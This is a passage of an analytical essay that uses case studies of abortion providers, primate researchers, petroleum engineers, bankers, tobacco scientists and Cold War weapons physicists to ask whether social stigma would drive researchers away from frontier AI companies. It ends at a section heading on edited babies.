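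In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, and told a random selection of them that the company gave to charity. The 434 workers in the final sample stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who read about the charity asked for about 12 percent less, an average of 14.0 cents rather than 15.8, though the difference was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings responded most strongly, giving up most of the extra pay they otherwise demanded.

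Her other experiment involved a real start-up that advertised data-entry work on Elance, a freelancing site. Among 79 applicants, those who read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid an average of $73, 44 percent less than the comparison group's $131. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of that effect, because the sample is small, a few very high bids in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and the message also included a promise of excellent service to customers.

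Burbano thinks that workers mostly took the charity message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. On Mechanical Turk, those who said the message made the company seem trustworthy also asked for less money. If she is right, even a selfish person would prefer the responsible employer, and her results are evidence about trust more than about stigma or conscience. Similarly, an AI engineer might avoid a company with a bad reputation because she doubts that it will honour her share options.

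### Executives in disreputable industries

The best attempt to isolate the effect of stigma on pay is Novak and Bilinski's (2018) *Social stigma and executive compensation*, which examined 82,625 yearly pay records of American executives from 1992 to 2012. Executives at alcohol, gambling and tobacco firms earned about $279,000 a year more than comparable executives elsewhere, in early-1980s prices, or 24 percent of average pay in the sample. The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco and less than $200,000 in each of the other two industries. Finance chiefs also received it, and their skills transfer easily between industries, so industry-specific talent is an unlikely explanation.

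The study also compared cases where public disapproval varied while the work stayed much the same. Tobacco firms paid a larger premium if their headquarters were in states that spent more per person on preventing smoking. An executive's private opinion of cigarettes presumably doesn't depend on the state budget, although her neighbours' views may influence it. Pay at firms making or selling firearms and military goods rose after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. This second comparison is less convincing, because the killings could have troubled the executives' own consciences and the United States was fighting two wars at the time. The tobacco comparison is limited too, because it relies on only 220 pay records.

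The study's strongest evidence is on how the stigma harms people's careers. Chief executives in the three industries held 14 percent fewer seats on other companies' boards, and those in tobacco held 35 percent fewer. Executives who left had 68 percent lower odds of finding a new job within five years. These are social costs in the sense of the worked example, because someone who sees nothing wrong with cigarettes would bear them too. In late 2026, by contrast, experience at a frontier company makes other employers more eager to hire an AI researcher.

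*The price of reputation* (Chen, Shen and Wang, 2023) also found that executives at alcohol, gambling and tobacco companies received higher total pay, and that their pay rose faster when the company did well. But *Are there any negative career consequences for executives*, which used data from outside the United States, found no significant pay difference and no lasting harm to directors' careers. The American premium may therefore depend on how Americans treat tobacco executives, or on how American boards set pay.

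### Pay at frontier AI companies

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 drove pay packages for the most elite AI researchers "into the hundreds of millions of dollars". In October 2026 Curi described some of the researchers challenging their employers as among the most highly paid scientists in the world, but gave no new figures. For everyone else, there is little pay data beyond Geoffrey Miller's loose range of hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year.

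The premiums in the wage studies are tiny compared with the pay of star researchers. For an engineer who could earn $300,000 at an uncontroversial company, the lowest Swiss estimate, 7.4 percent, comes to about $22,000 a year, and the 24 percent that American executives received comes to $72,000. A $100 million package spread over four years pays about $68,000 a day. The $643,000 premium in tobacco is roughly $2 million in today's prices, so if a star researcher needed the same premium as a tobacco executive to accept the stigma, her employer could cover it with about a month's pay.

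So the companies can clearly afford to compensate their best researchers for a good deal of disapproval, but that doesn't mean they are doing so now. Smith's two explanations for the pay of opera singers both apply here, and Curi attributes the enormous packages to scarcity. A bidding war between AI companies also doesn't show much about how much extra pay researchers require to do AI work they think wrong, because a researcher who objects to all the companies has the same objection whichever offer she takes. It would be more informative to compare the pay the same person demands from a frontier AI company with what she demands from an equally rich employer that nobody condemns.

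Star researchers are also the wrong people to look at if we want to know who might leave. Disapproval that a researcher would want another $100,000 to put up with won't drive her out if she is paid $5 million more than the least she would accept, but it might drive out someone who earns $400,000 and has a good offer elsewhere. Pay at that level rarely makes the news, and even a reliable median salary would not show how close someone is to refusing the work.

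The dollar value of a moral cost may change as people get richer. Someone with $20 million in the bank may not want another $100,000 enough to put up with her sister's contempt. In the gun experiment, workers were more likely to pay for the less harmful option when wages were higher, which fits the idea that people spend more on acting morally when they can afford it. Better-paid Swedes may have given up as many kronor as worse-paid ones, although the wage gap was 16.3 percent near the bottom of the wage distribution and 3.3 percent near the top, because 3.3 percent of a salary five times as large is about the same amount of money. But a researcher who fears landing in a "permanent underclass" once AI does most jobs may want the money very badly, however much she already has.

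Companies can also win people back without paying them more by making the work seem less wrong. Novak and Bilinski found that alcohol, gambling and tobacco firms with charitable and community programmes paid their executives a smaller premium. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. In the worked example, a safety commitment that lowered the wavering researcher's moral cost by $100,000 would bring her back at her old salary and save the company the $600,000 a year that the raise would have cost.

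## Did stigma shrink other professions?

A frontier AI company can pay its staff to put up with disapproval. Most employers have less money, and some have faced far more disapproval. American abortion clinics and laboratories that experiment on monkeys have faced condemnation for decades. Oil companies and banks fell into disrepute more recently, and far fewer graduates then went to work for them. But stigma always coincided with something else, such as a new law, a series of firebombs or a wave of layoffs, so we can't determine its effect from the numbers alone.

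### Abortion provision

Few legal occupations in rich countries carry as much stigma as providing abortions in the United States. The National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report* describes protesters who shout at clinic staff through bullhorns, follow them to their cars and send notes calling them murderers. For some years an anti-abortion website called the "Nuremberg Files" listed more than 200 providers in the style of a wanted poster, with their photographs, addresses and number plates.

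The number of places that provide abortions fell by 45 percent between 1982 and 2020, from 2,908 to 1,603, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *Total number of abortion providers down since 1982*. Hospitals and doctors' offices account for the whole decline. Hospitals fell from 1,405 to 530 and doctors' offices from 714 to 266, while clinics rose slightly, from 789 to 807. So abortion moved out of general medicine into clinics, many of them specialised, whose staff know when they take the job that it involves abortions.

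Many doctors who did not provide abortions had wanted to. In the early 2000s, only about half of the American trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology who intended to provide abortions went on to do so. Researchers later interviewed 30 doctors who had trained around that time in four programmes that routinely taught abortion. Eighteen had wanted to offer elective abortions, but only three of the 30 were doing so.

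The obstacle to providing abortions was usually an employer or a colleague. A senior partner at a Midwestern practice told one applicant, "If you join this group, you will not be performing abortion procedures." She took the job because the only other practice in the area had the same rule. Her partners later refused to let her work at an abortion clinic in her spare time because they didn't want her name associated with it. Another doctor gave up because nurses at her hospital wouldn't assist. A third saw colleagues record the occasional abortion as a miscarriage. Only three of the doctors who did not provide abortions gave violence as a main reason.

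Stigma clearly affected these careers, but shame had little to do with it. Most of these doctors had not changed their minds about abortion, but people who disapproved of it decided whom to hire and what the hospital would allow. Some employers had other motives, such as the lower cost of sending patients to a specialised clinic. Because only about a quarter of the programmes' graduates agreed to take part, the interviews are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

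A larger survey also found that employers matter a great deal. KFF's *A National Survey of OBGYNs' Experiences After Dobbs* (2023) covered 569 office-based obstetrician-gynaecologists, of whom 18 percent provided abortions. Among those who didn't, 44 percent cited a policy at their practice or institution, and 13 percent cited safety. In states with bans or other limits, about three in ten said they personally opposed abortion. Some workplace policies may themselves reflect stigma, because a practice may forbid abortions for fear of losing patients who disapprove. But a Catholic hospital would probably forbid them even if everyone in town approved. The survey doesn't show how much of the 44 percent falls into each group.

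Violence is a clearer rival explanation, since a doctor who stops after a bombing is responding to force rather than stigma. Anti-abortion activists carried out more than 300 attacks between 1973 and 2003. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) compared the same counties before and after attacks and found that the number of providers fell by 6 to 9 percent. Murders had nearly ten times the average effect, though they were too rare for a precise estimate. Increases in neighbouring counties offset about two-thirds of the fall in abortions, and possibly all of it. Births in the targeted counties rose by about 1 percent for a few months and then returned to normal. Only about 14 percent of the counties with providers had ever had an attack, so violence explains only a small part of the national decline unless fear spread well beyond those counties.

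In recent years, the law has done more than stigma to reduce the number of abortion clinics. In *Dobbs* (2022), the Supreme Court let states ban abortion. The country had 753 clinics at the end of 2025, down from 807 in 2020, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *Abortion in the United States*. The 13 states with total bans lost all 62 of their clinics, while the rest of the country gained eight.

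Most clinicians who provided abortions continued to do so after some states banned the procedure. *Relocation Post-Dobbs Among Clinicians Providing Abortions* (Howard, Bornstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 78 clinicians who had worked in states that went on to ban abortion, either entirely or after six weeks of pregnancy. Thirteen had stopped providing abortions, 27 had moved their practice to another state, and 38 had done neither. Among 227 clinicians elsewhere, only four had stopped. The survey recruited through professional mailing lists, which probably favoured the most committed clinicians. Still, moving to another state suggests a strong commitment to work that many people consider murder.

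Stigma still harms those who stay. For *Dynamics of stigma in abortion work* (2011), Harris, Debbink and colleagues ran six group sessions with 17 workers at one American clinic. Some hid their job because they feared judgement or violence. Others told people, partly because hiding it felt false. Both choices damaged relationships. *Abortion stigma among abortion providers in high-income countries* (Bernard, Niemann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies and found links between stigma and burnout. In one of them, staff who reported high stigma had almost four times the odds of job strain. The review also discusses Harris's "legitimacy paradox", in which providers keep quiet because of the stigma and their silence makes the work seem rare and disreputable.

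Yet *Providers' experiences with abortion care*, a review of research from six continents, found that many providers are proud of their work and think it is important. That may be partly because people who found the stigma unbearable had presumably quit and so weren't interviewed.

Stigma therefore probably did much to push abortion out of ordinary hospitals and group practices, but it did much less to stop abortions. American clinicians provided 1,126,000 of them in 2025, 21 percent more than in 2020, and online clinics accounted for about a quarter. The workforce may even have become better trained. More than half of the physicians in Howard and colleagues' sample had completed or were completing a specialist fellowship in family planning, although the mailing lists would also have favoured such physicians.

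### Animal research

In August 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), sent the Animal Liberation Front an email headed "You win", promising to stop experimenting on animals (Erlandson 2006, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*). Ringach had been studying how the brains of macaque monkeys process what they see, which might one day help engineers build visual implants for blind people. American Scientist's *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars* describes him as a tenured professor who gave up a successful, funded programme after constant harassment. Attacks on UCLA researchers continued. In February 2008 a firebomb went off at the home of Edythe London, a professor of psychiatry, in the second attack on her in four months.

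Campaigners had condemned Ringach's research on monkeys, but he gave it up because of threats to his family, and there is no sign that he had come to feel ashamed of it. He also lost unusually little by stopping, since a tenured professor can give up monkey research and keep his salary, his title and most of his expertise. By 2016 he was publishing research on the visual cortex of mice.

In 2015 Nikos Logothetis, a leading brain researcher in Germany, announced that he would give up primate research after activists released undercover footage from his laboratory. He complained that other scientists had not supported him enough. He later agreed to move to a new primate research centre in Shanghai, so the condemnation he faced in Germany may have affected where he did primate research more than whether he continued it.

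Scientists defended both men in public, but only after the two had decided to stop. The Daily Bruin's *Discuss, don't threaten, research* (2006) is an open letter from UCLA neurobiologists supporting Ringach and his family. In the version on the newspaper's older site, they also complain that the campus was apathetic and that the university had offered little beyond a press release and some security. The Society for Neuroscience's *SfN Submits Letter to the Editor to Science* (2015) called the German campaign deeply troubling and urged the police and courts to act against harassment. Support from a colleague in the first week of an attack probably comforts a scientist more than a letter in *Science* a month after he has given in.

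Two famous cases can't establish how often activism changes scientists' research. In January 2011 the journal *Nature* emailed a survey on animal research to roughly 20,000 biologists, and about 1,000 biomedical scientists replied. Faunalytics' *Animal Research*, a summary of the results, reports that nearly a quarter said animal-rights activism had harmed them or someone they knew. Of those, 15 percent, or about one in 30 of all respondents, had changed their research because of it.

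The same survey asked scientists about their own doubts. Of 107 who said they had once had misgivings about using animals in a particular study, 54 had changed what they were doing. So private doubts led to a change about half the time, and activism about a seventh of the time. The comparison is unfair to the activists, because many people in the activism group only knew someone who had suffered, so they had less reason to change anything, and because activists may have caused some of the doubts. Still, the difference fits the evidence from the Zurich experiments, where conscience seemed to matter more than embarrassment.

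American laboratories used 60,920 primates in 2025 and held another 45,510 for future use, according to the *Annual Report Summary* (2026) from APHIS, the government agency that inspects them. The number used was slightly higher than the 60,433 in the previous *Annual Report Summary* (2025) and close to its level in the mid-2000s, when Ringach stopped. The number of animals is a poor measure of the number of scientists, and drug companies use many of the monkeys. The field might also have grown without harassment. Still, if harassment had driven out a large share of primate researchers, we'd expect to see some sign of it in these numbers.

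Government may cause the next decline in primate research. The campaign group Rise for Animals notes that federal agencies have recently called for fewer experiments on primates, and that one national primate centre is in talks about becoming a sanctuary. Condemnation of the research may well have influenced the officials. If so, it will have affected scientists through funding decisions made twenty years after the firebombs.

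### Petroleum engineering

Petroleum engineering seems at first to be the clearest case of a profession that shrank because of stigma. Enrolment in American undergraduate programmes reached a record 11,332 in 2014, according to Oil & Gas 360, and had fallen to 6,263 by autumn 2017, according to *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. By 2023 the total fall had reached 75 percent. Yet the average petroleum engineering graduate earned 40 percent more than the average computer science graduate, according to Business Insider (2023).

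Enrolment has tended to follow the price of oil, but the Daily Caller News Foundation, summarising an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that enrolment fell by about half between 2016 and 2021 while the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, almost doubled. Part of the reported explanation was that students didn't want to be seen working for companies they blamed for climate change. But they also feared that they would eventually lose their jobs because of the move to green energy, which is a financial worry.

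However, enrolment lags the oil price by two and a half years, according to JPT. The figure comes from Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University who has surveyed petroleum engineering departments every year since 1992. We should therefore compare enrolment in autumn 2016 with the price in spring 2014, which was almost $110 a barrel, and enrolment in autumn 2021 with the price in spring 2019, which was about $70. The price fell by more than a third between those two springs, so enrolment was still following it. Inflation makes the fall larger. JPT worked out that $80 oil in November 2023 was worth only $62 in 2014 dollars.

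The industry also lost more than 300,000 jobs in the slump, JPT reported in 2016. Students who read about the job losses had a good reason to switch to another kind of engineering, whatever they thought about climate change.

Enrolment has also collapsed where stigma was weak. When oil prices crashed in the 1980s, few students had heard of climate change, but enrolment fell so far that it left a gap in the industry's workforce for decades. Texas Tech is in a part of the country where oil supports much of the economy and hardly anyone would be ashamed to work in it. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, the university had only about a fifth as many petroleum undergraduates in 2019 as in 2015. That fall was at least as steep as the national one and happened over a shorter period. If disapproval had been the main cause, enrolment should have fallen less in Texas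 than in the rest of the country.

The recovery also suggests that jobs mattered more than stigma. About 660 students were due to graduate in 2024, down from a peak of 2,615 in 2017, and companies competed for them, with some students getting several offers. The number of first- and second-year students had already risen by 13 percent, even though the industry's reputation on climate had not obviously improved.

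University research has not recovered in the same way. JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Research Shifts Focus From Oil and Gas to New Horizons* found in late 2024 that undergraduate enrolment was rising while the number of researchers training in oil and gas topics was dropping sharply. Funding for petroleum research had dried up, and professors were moving to alternative energy. Funders may have been embarrassed by oil or may just have seen a better future elsewhere, but in either case doctoral students who need grants will choose topics that are funded.

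Stigma may have deepened the slump and slowed the recovery, and it probably had some effect on students with several good options. But the oil price and the layoffs are enough to explain most of the decline.

### Finance after 2008

For decades before the financial crisis, banks drew in graduates of the best American universities. Among men who left Harvard around 1970, 5 percent were working in finance 15 years later, compared with 15 percent of those who left around 1990, according to Harvard Magazine's *Flocking to Finance* (2008). The banks then helped cause the crisis, which severely damaged the world economy, and for a few years bankers were among the most disliked people in the United States.

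The share of job-taking Harvard seniors who went into finance fell from 23 percent in 2008 to 11.5 percent in 2009, Bhayani reported in the student newspaper, *The Harvard Crimson*. But the share going into consulting, which few people blamed for the crash, fell almost as steeply, from 16 percent to around 8 or 9 percent. Both kinds of firm had cut their hiring. Harvard's business school had sent 45 percent of its graduates into finance just before the crash, and *Harvard & Wall St* (Byrne 2013) likewise attributes the later decline to layoffs, hiring cuts and a restructured industry that made the jobs less attractive.

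The best time to look for an effect of stigma is after hiring began to recover. In 2012 The Harvard Crimson reported that finance was recovering but attracting fewer seniors, 8.8 percent compared with 10.5 percent the year before. The Occupy Wall Street protests had taken place in between, so condemnation could have caused the drop. However, the survey had only about 420 respondents, so the difference amounts to seven people at most.

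In 2013, 15 percent of Harvard graduates went to Wall Street, a large increase from 2012. AlterNet's *Even Harvard Grads Don't Want to Work on Wall St. Anymore* (2013), the source of that figure, presented it as a rejection of banking by comparing it with the years before the crash. Finance is now again one of the most common first jobs for Harvard graduates.

Some graduates may have gone elsewhere for moral reasons. In 2011 education was the most popular sector among seniors entering work, with 11.4 percent. The Harvard Crimson attributed this mainly to Teach for America, which places graduates in poor schools and recruits heavily on campus. About 18 percent of the class had applied to its programme. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of education's popularity came from dislike of banks and how much from the presence of a respectable employer that was hiring. A similar employer might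 help critics of AI companies more than further denunciation would.

The evidence for stigma as a cause is weaker in banking than in petroleum engineering. Harvard is only one university, but its graduates are unusually employable and could turn down bank jobs, so any effect of stigma should be easier to see there. When banks started hiring again, many graduates took the jobs.

### Tobacco

Tobacco companies have had a bad reputation for longer than the banks, but they kept finding scientists to hire. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, the American companies set up a joint research committee. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. By 1980 almost no independent scientists doubted that cigarettes killed people, but Philip Morris could still hire Victor DeNoble, a young psychologist,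 to study nicotine in rats. In 1989 Brown & Williamson hired the biochemist Jeffrey Wigand to lead its research for about $300,000 a year.

Both men later gave evidence against the industry. DeNoble's job had been to help find a substitute for nicotine that would do less damage to the heart, and Wigand had joined hoping to develop a safer cigarette. A company that most people consider harmful can therefore recruit someone who agrees with them if it offers that person work on reducing the harm. Frontier AI companies make a similar offer to safety researchers, and their offer may be more sincere.

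Philip Morris International now says it employs well over a thousand scientists, engineers and technicians, mainly to work on products that it presents as less harmful than cigarettes. The tobacco industry still carries a stigma in their wider profession. Some universities refuse its money, and some medical journals won't publish research it has funded. Nobody has studied the pay and later careers of these scientists as Novak and Bilinski did for tobacco executives. The companies may have had to pay more for scientists or hire weaker ones, but they have not visibly run short of them.

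### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five occupations. The ratings of stigma are rough judgements, since no survey has measured all five in the same way.

| Occupation | Intensity of stigma | Ease of leaving | Pay | Support from peers | Likely effect of stigma on numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion provision (US) | Very high, with violence | Easy for most gynaecologists, who can drop abortions and keep their practice | Most gynaecologists earn their living from other care | Strong in clinics, often weak in hospitals and group practices | Large in general medicine, small in clinics |
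| Primate research | High for a few targets, with violence | Fairly easy with tenure, at the cost of years of work | Academic salary, whichever animal they study | Real but often late | A few scientists left, and the field stayed about as large |
| Petroleum engineering (US) | Moderate, and low in oil regions | Easy for students, harder for engineers | High but insecure | Strong in the industry | Probably small beside the oil price |
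| Finance after 2008 | High for a few years | Easy for new graduates | High | Strong | Hard to detect |
| Tobacco science | High | Unclear, as the job may put off other employers | High for executives, little known for scientists | Strong inside the companies, weak outside | No visible shortage |

Stigma had the most effect in general medicine, where doctors could stop doing the condemned work and keep their careers, and where their colleagues and employers wanted them to stop. Either condition alone seems to have less effect. Ringach could also have stopped without losing his job, but his colleagues wanted him to continue, and he stopped only after threats to his family. The graduates who joined banks could easily have gone elsewhere, but their future colleagues saw nothing wrong with banking.

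Petroleum engineering lost three-quarters of its students even though it paid better than software, because students doubted that the jobs would last. A fall in enrollment caused by worries about job security is easy to mistake for a moral objection to the industry.

When people left stigmatised work, others usually took it over as long as someone kept paying for it. Clinics took over from hospitals, and providers in neighbouring counties took over where a clinic had burned. This supports the replacement argument for an occupation as a whole, though not for a patient with no clinic within 200 miles. The support is weaker where the work depends on a few people with rare skills, as with Ringach's experiments, which nobody else took over.

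The cases also suggest that people who stay in condemned work are not always indifferent to its morality. Abortion clinics have kept many people who have strong moral convictions and believe they are doing good. Indifferent people and convinced people can both ignore critics, so an AI company that lost its doubters might end up with a larger share of both. Little evidence from any of the five occupations shows whether those who stayed were less able.

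Five occupations are too few to establish a rule, and all of them still exist, so the table could not have included an occupation that stigma had wiped out. But if the pattern holds, stigma is unlikely to change AI researchers' career choices, because their colleagues admire the work and their employers are hiring. The doctors who gave up abortion mostly did so because a senior partner or a hospital would not accept them otherwise. The equivalent for AI would be universities and software firms refusing to hire anyone from a frontier AI company, but at present they compete for such people.

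## Have scientists abandoned research because it was condemned?

Scientists depend on their colleagues at least as much as the doctors who gave up abortion did, since other scientists review their papers, award their grants and decide whether to hire them. If condemnation can end a line of research, it should be most likely to when it comes from other scientists. Physicists condemned a line of research on a large scale in the 1980s but didn't stop it. Biologists have had more success, though mostly with research that hardly anyone had begun.

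### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos to help build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, describes him as the only scientist who left wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

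Rotblat stopped working on the bomb because his reason for building it had disappeared. Nobody had condemned him, since hardly anyone outside the project knew it existed. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and he spent years wondering why they stayed. They most often told him that they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. This is one man's impression 40 years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent his colleagues' answer about curiosity.

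His colleagues also learned very little from his departure. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone who might have left if others did would have heard only about a family problem.

A few physicists refused to join the atomic bomb project. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation, and so did Franco Rasetti, a former collaborator of Enrico Fermi. Because they never joined, they don't appear in any count of scientists who left.

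Far more scientists were willing to sign a petition. In July 1945, 70 people at the project's Chicago laboratory, including the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition was dated the day after the first bomb test and did not ask anyone to stop working. Signing may still have been risky. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, thinks officials used these lists for retaliation.

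### The Star Wars boycott

By the late 1960s many younger scientists were willing to condemn military research openly. *An Ethical Evolution* (2015), a review in American Scientist of Sarah Bridger's history of Cold War weapons research, describes how opponents of the Vietnam War picketed laboratories and pressed universities to cut their military ties. JASON, an elite group that advised the Pentagon, could no longer attract the best young scientists. Government work instead drew "loyal talent eager to work within the defense establishment." The government then heard less dissent from its own advisers, which worked against the critics.

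The largest boycott, in the 1980s, was of President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, which was meant to build a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. The programme was to spend $26 billion on research in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which Thomsen reprints in full in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018). The signers thought that the shield would not work and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. Their answer to the replacement argument was that a professor who took the money would do harm even if somebody else could have done the same research, because it would lend a university's name to the programme and help it win support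 in Congress.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to boycott research for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986), they included 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20 US physics departments. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, counted 21 Nobel laureates among them. Kogut was one of the organisers, but the names were public, so others could check his count. Campaigners in Britain circulated a similar pledge, and Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments they reached signed it.

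No campaign against AI companies has won nearly this much support among the people it most wanted to reach. Yet the programme did not run short of applicants. In the first months of 1986, its university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund only a tenth of them. Nine out of ten applicants could have joined the boycott, and the office could still have spent its whole budget. With fewer proposals to choose from, it might have funded worse research, but nobody seems to have measured that.

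Many of the petition's signers were not researchers the SDI programme needed. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, said that the vast majority worked in fields of no use to it. He had an interest in saying so, but the evidence from Cornell partly supports him. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that the head of electrical engineering there estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, and that the most likely participants were in fields such as microwave physics and particle beams. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed, but the petition had made less progress among engineers. A theorist who studies galaxies probably gave up nothing by refusing SDI money. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, for whom the programme had little to do with missiles and was a way to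 pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals.

Many physicists who disliked the SDI missile shield saw nothing wrong with studying it. A polling firm interviewed 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for the poll, so it had no motive to exaggerate support for the research. AI researchers who want regulation but keep training larger models are in a similar position.

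The boycott also imposed almost no penalty on anyone who ignored it. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus, but they backed down. A university vice-president saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do the work. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but still urged extreme caution in pressuring colleagues. By contrast, Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that he was not particularly interested in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. A physicist therefore risked more by speaking out, which could mean losing grants, than by taking SDI money and facing some awkwardness with colleagues.

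Staff at the government and industrial laboratories had much more to lose. They usually couldn't choose who funded their work, so a pledge might have meant promising to resign. Opponents there circulated a milder letter asking Congress to limit the programme. It had more than 2,000 signatures by October 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. Like the AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, the letter's signers asked the government to act and kept their jobs.

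Kogut told the newspaper that he wanted to slow SDI's growth until Congress reconsidered it, and this part of the plan may have had some success. Congress cut the request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and Scribner attributed such cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger over the administration's new reading of an arms-control treaty. The physicists surely helped damage that credibility, but they could have given Congress the same technical advice without refusing any money, so we can't credit the cut to the boycott itself. One signer, the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow, thought that physicists objected to the shield more on scientific than on moral grounds.

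### Livermore

While professors signed pledges, thousands of people protested outside the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where scientists design nuclear weapons. Police arrested more than 1,200 of the 3,000 demonstrators at one protest in 1982. Paul Brown, a weapons scientist there, wrote in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989) that driving past the demonstrators made him and his colleagues think harder about the ethics of their work. They came away more convinced that it was right. By 1989 fewer than 100 protesters usually turned up.

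Brown was defending his laboratory at a conference, so he is not a neutral witness. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson is a better one. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he had been an antinuclear activist before he moved to Livermore in 1987. The laboratory did not let him past the cafeteria, but he shared houses with its employees, went to their churches, joined their sports league and interviewed dozens of weapons scientists.

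In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson reports that more of the scientists were liberals than conservatives, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about 70 percent of those he talked to were active Christians. When he asked why they had taken the job, they mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the supercomputers, but rarely politics. A professor who had trained several of them told him that his gentler students went to the weapons laboratories and the ruthless ones became professors.

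The nuclear weapons scientists defended their work on moral grounds, arguing that nuclear weapons prevent wars. Some thought their work was more ethical than making landmines or napalm, because armies actually use those. One believed he had saved millions of lives by helping to prevent a third world war. A protester who told these scientists that nuclear war would be a catastrophe was repeating what they already believed and saw as the reason for their work.

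Most of them seem to have learned this defence on the job. Gusterson writes in his book *Nuclear Rites* that the laboratory reshapes its employees' identities and "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. This matches the warning people gave 80,000 Hours about new staff at AI companies. Leaving also gets harder with time, because secrecy can prevent designers from showing their work to other employers.

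In Gusterson's interviews, one scientist after another told him that he was lucky to be talking to someone who thought about ethics, because their colleagues didn't. The laboratory gave them no place to discuss ethics together, so each could believe that he was the only one with doubts. More discussion might not have led anyone to leave, however. From the mid-1980s the Catholic bishop of Oakland hosted private meetings between weapons scientists, academics and clergy. Brown, who helped plan the meetings and valued them, reported only that the participants came to understand each other better.

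MIT News reports that some Christian scientists suffered greatly when local churches, whose opinion they cared about, attacked the laboratory. A few employees left, including Donald King, an administrator who joined the antinuclear movement. But the laboratories replaced their losses, and Gusterson found that they had roughly as many weapons scientists long after the Cold War as during it. His method would miss some doubters, since he met most of his subjects through other weapons scientists, and people who had resigned were less likely to be at church in Livermore.

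### Human cloning

Biologists have left some research undone for decades, including cloning a human. In February 1997 a team near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and people immediately asked whether someone would clone a human. Ian Wilmut, who led the team, opposed human cloning. So did most other scientists, along with churches, doctors and politicians of almost every party. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for it. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The US Congress never passed a national ban, but the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over any attempt and several states passed their own laws.

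A handful of people announced that they would clone a baby anyway. In December 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious sect, said it had succeeded, but it never produced any evidence. No one has shown that a cloned person exists.

Geoffrey Miller used human cloning as an example of stigma leading to a ban. It is a poor test of what stigma can do alone, because the disgust and the first legal measures arrived within weeks of each other. Scientists also had a practical reason not to clone people. Wilmut's team made 277 reconstructed eggs to produce Dolly, and other cloned animals often died young or were born with defects. Few patients wanted the procedure, since infertile couples had other options, and hardly any scientists had to abandon a career.

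The taboo against cloning a human baby did not extend to most of the related science, and scientists were much less willing to give up related research that had a use. Researchers in Oregon reported in 2013 that they had cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Both results brought human cloning technically closer.

### Edited babies

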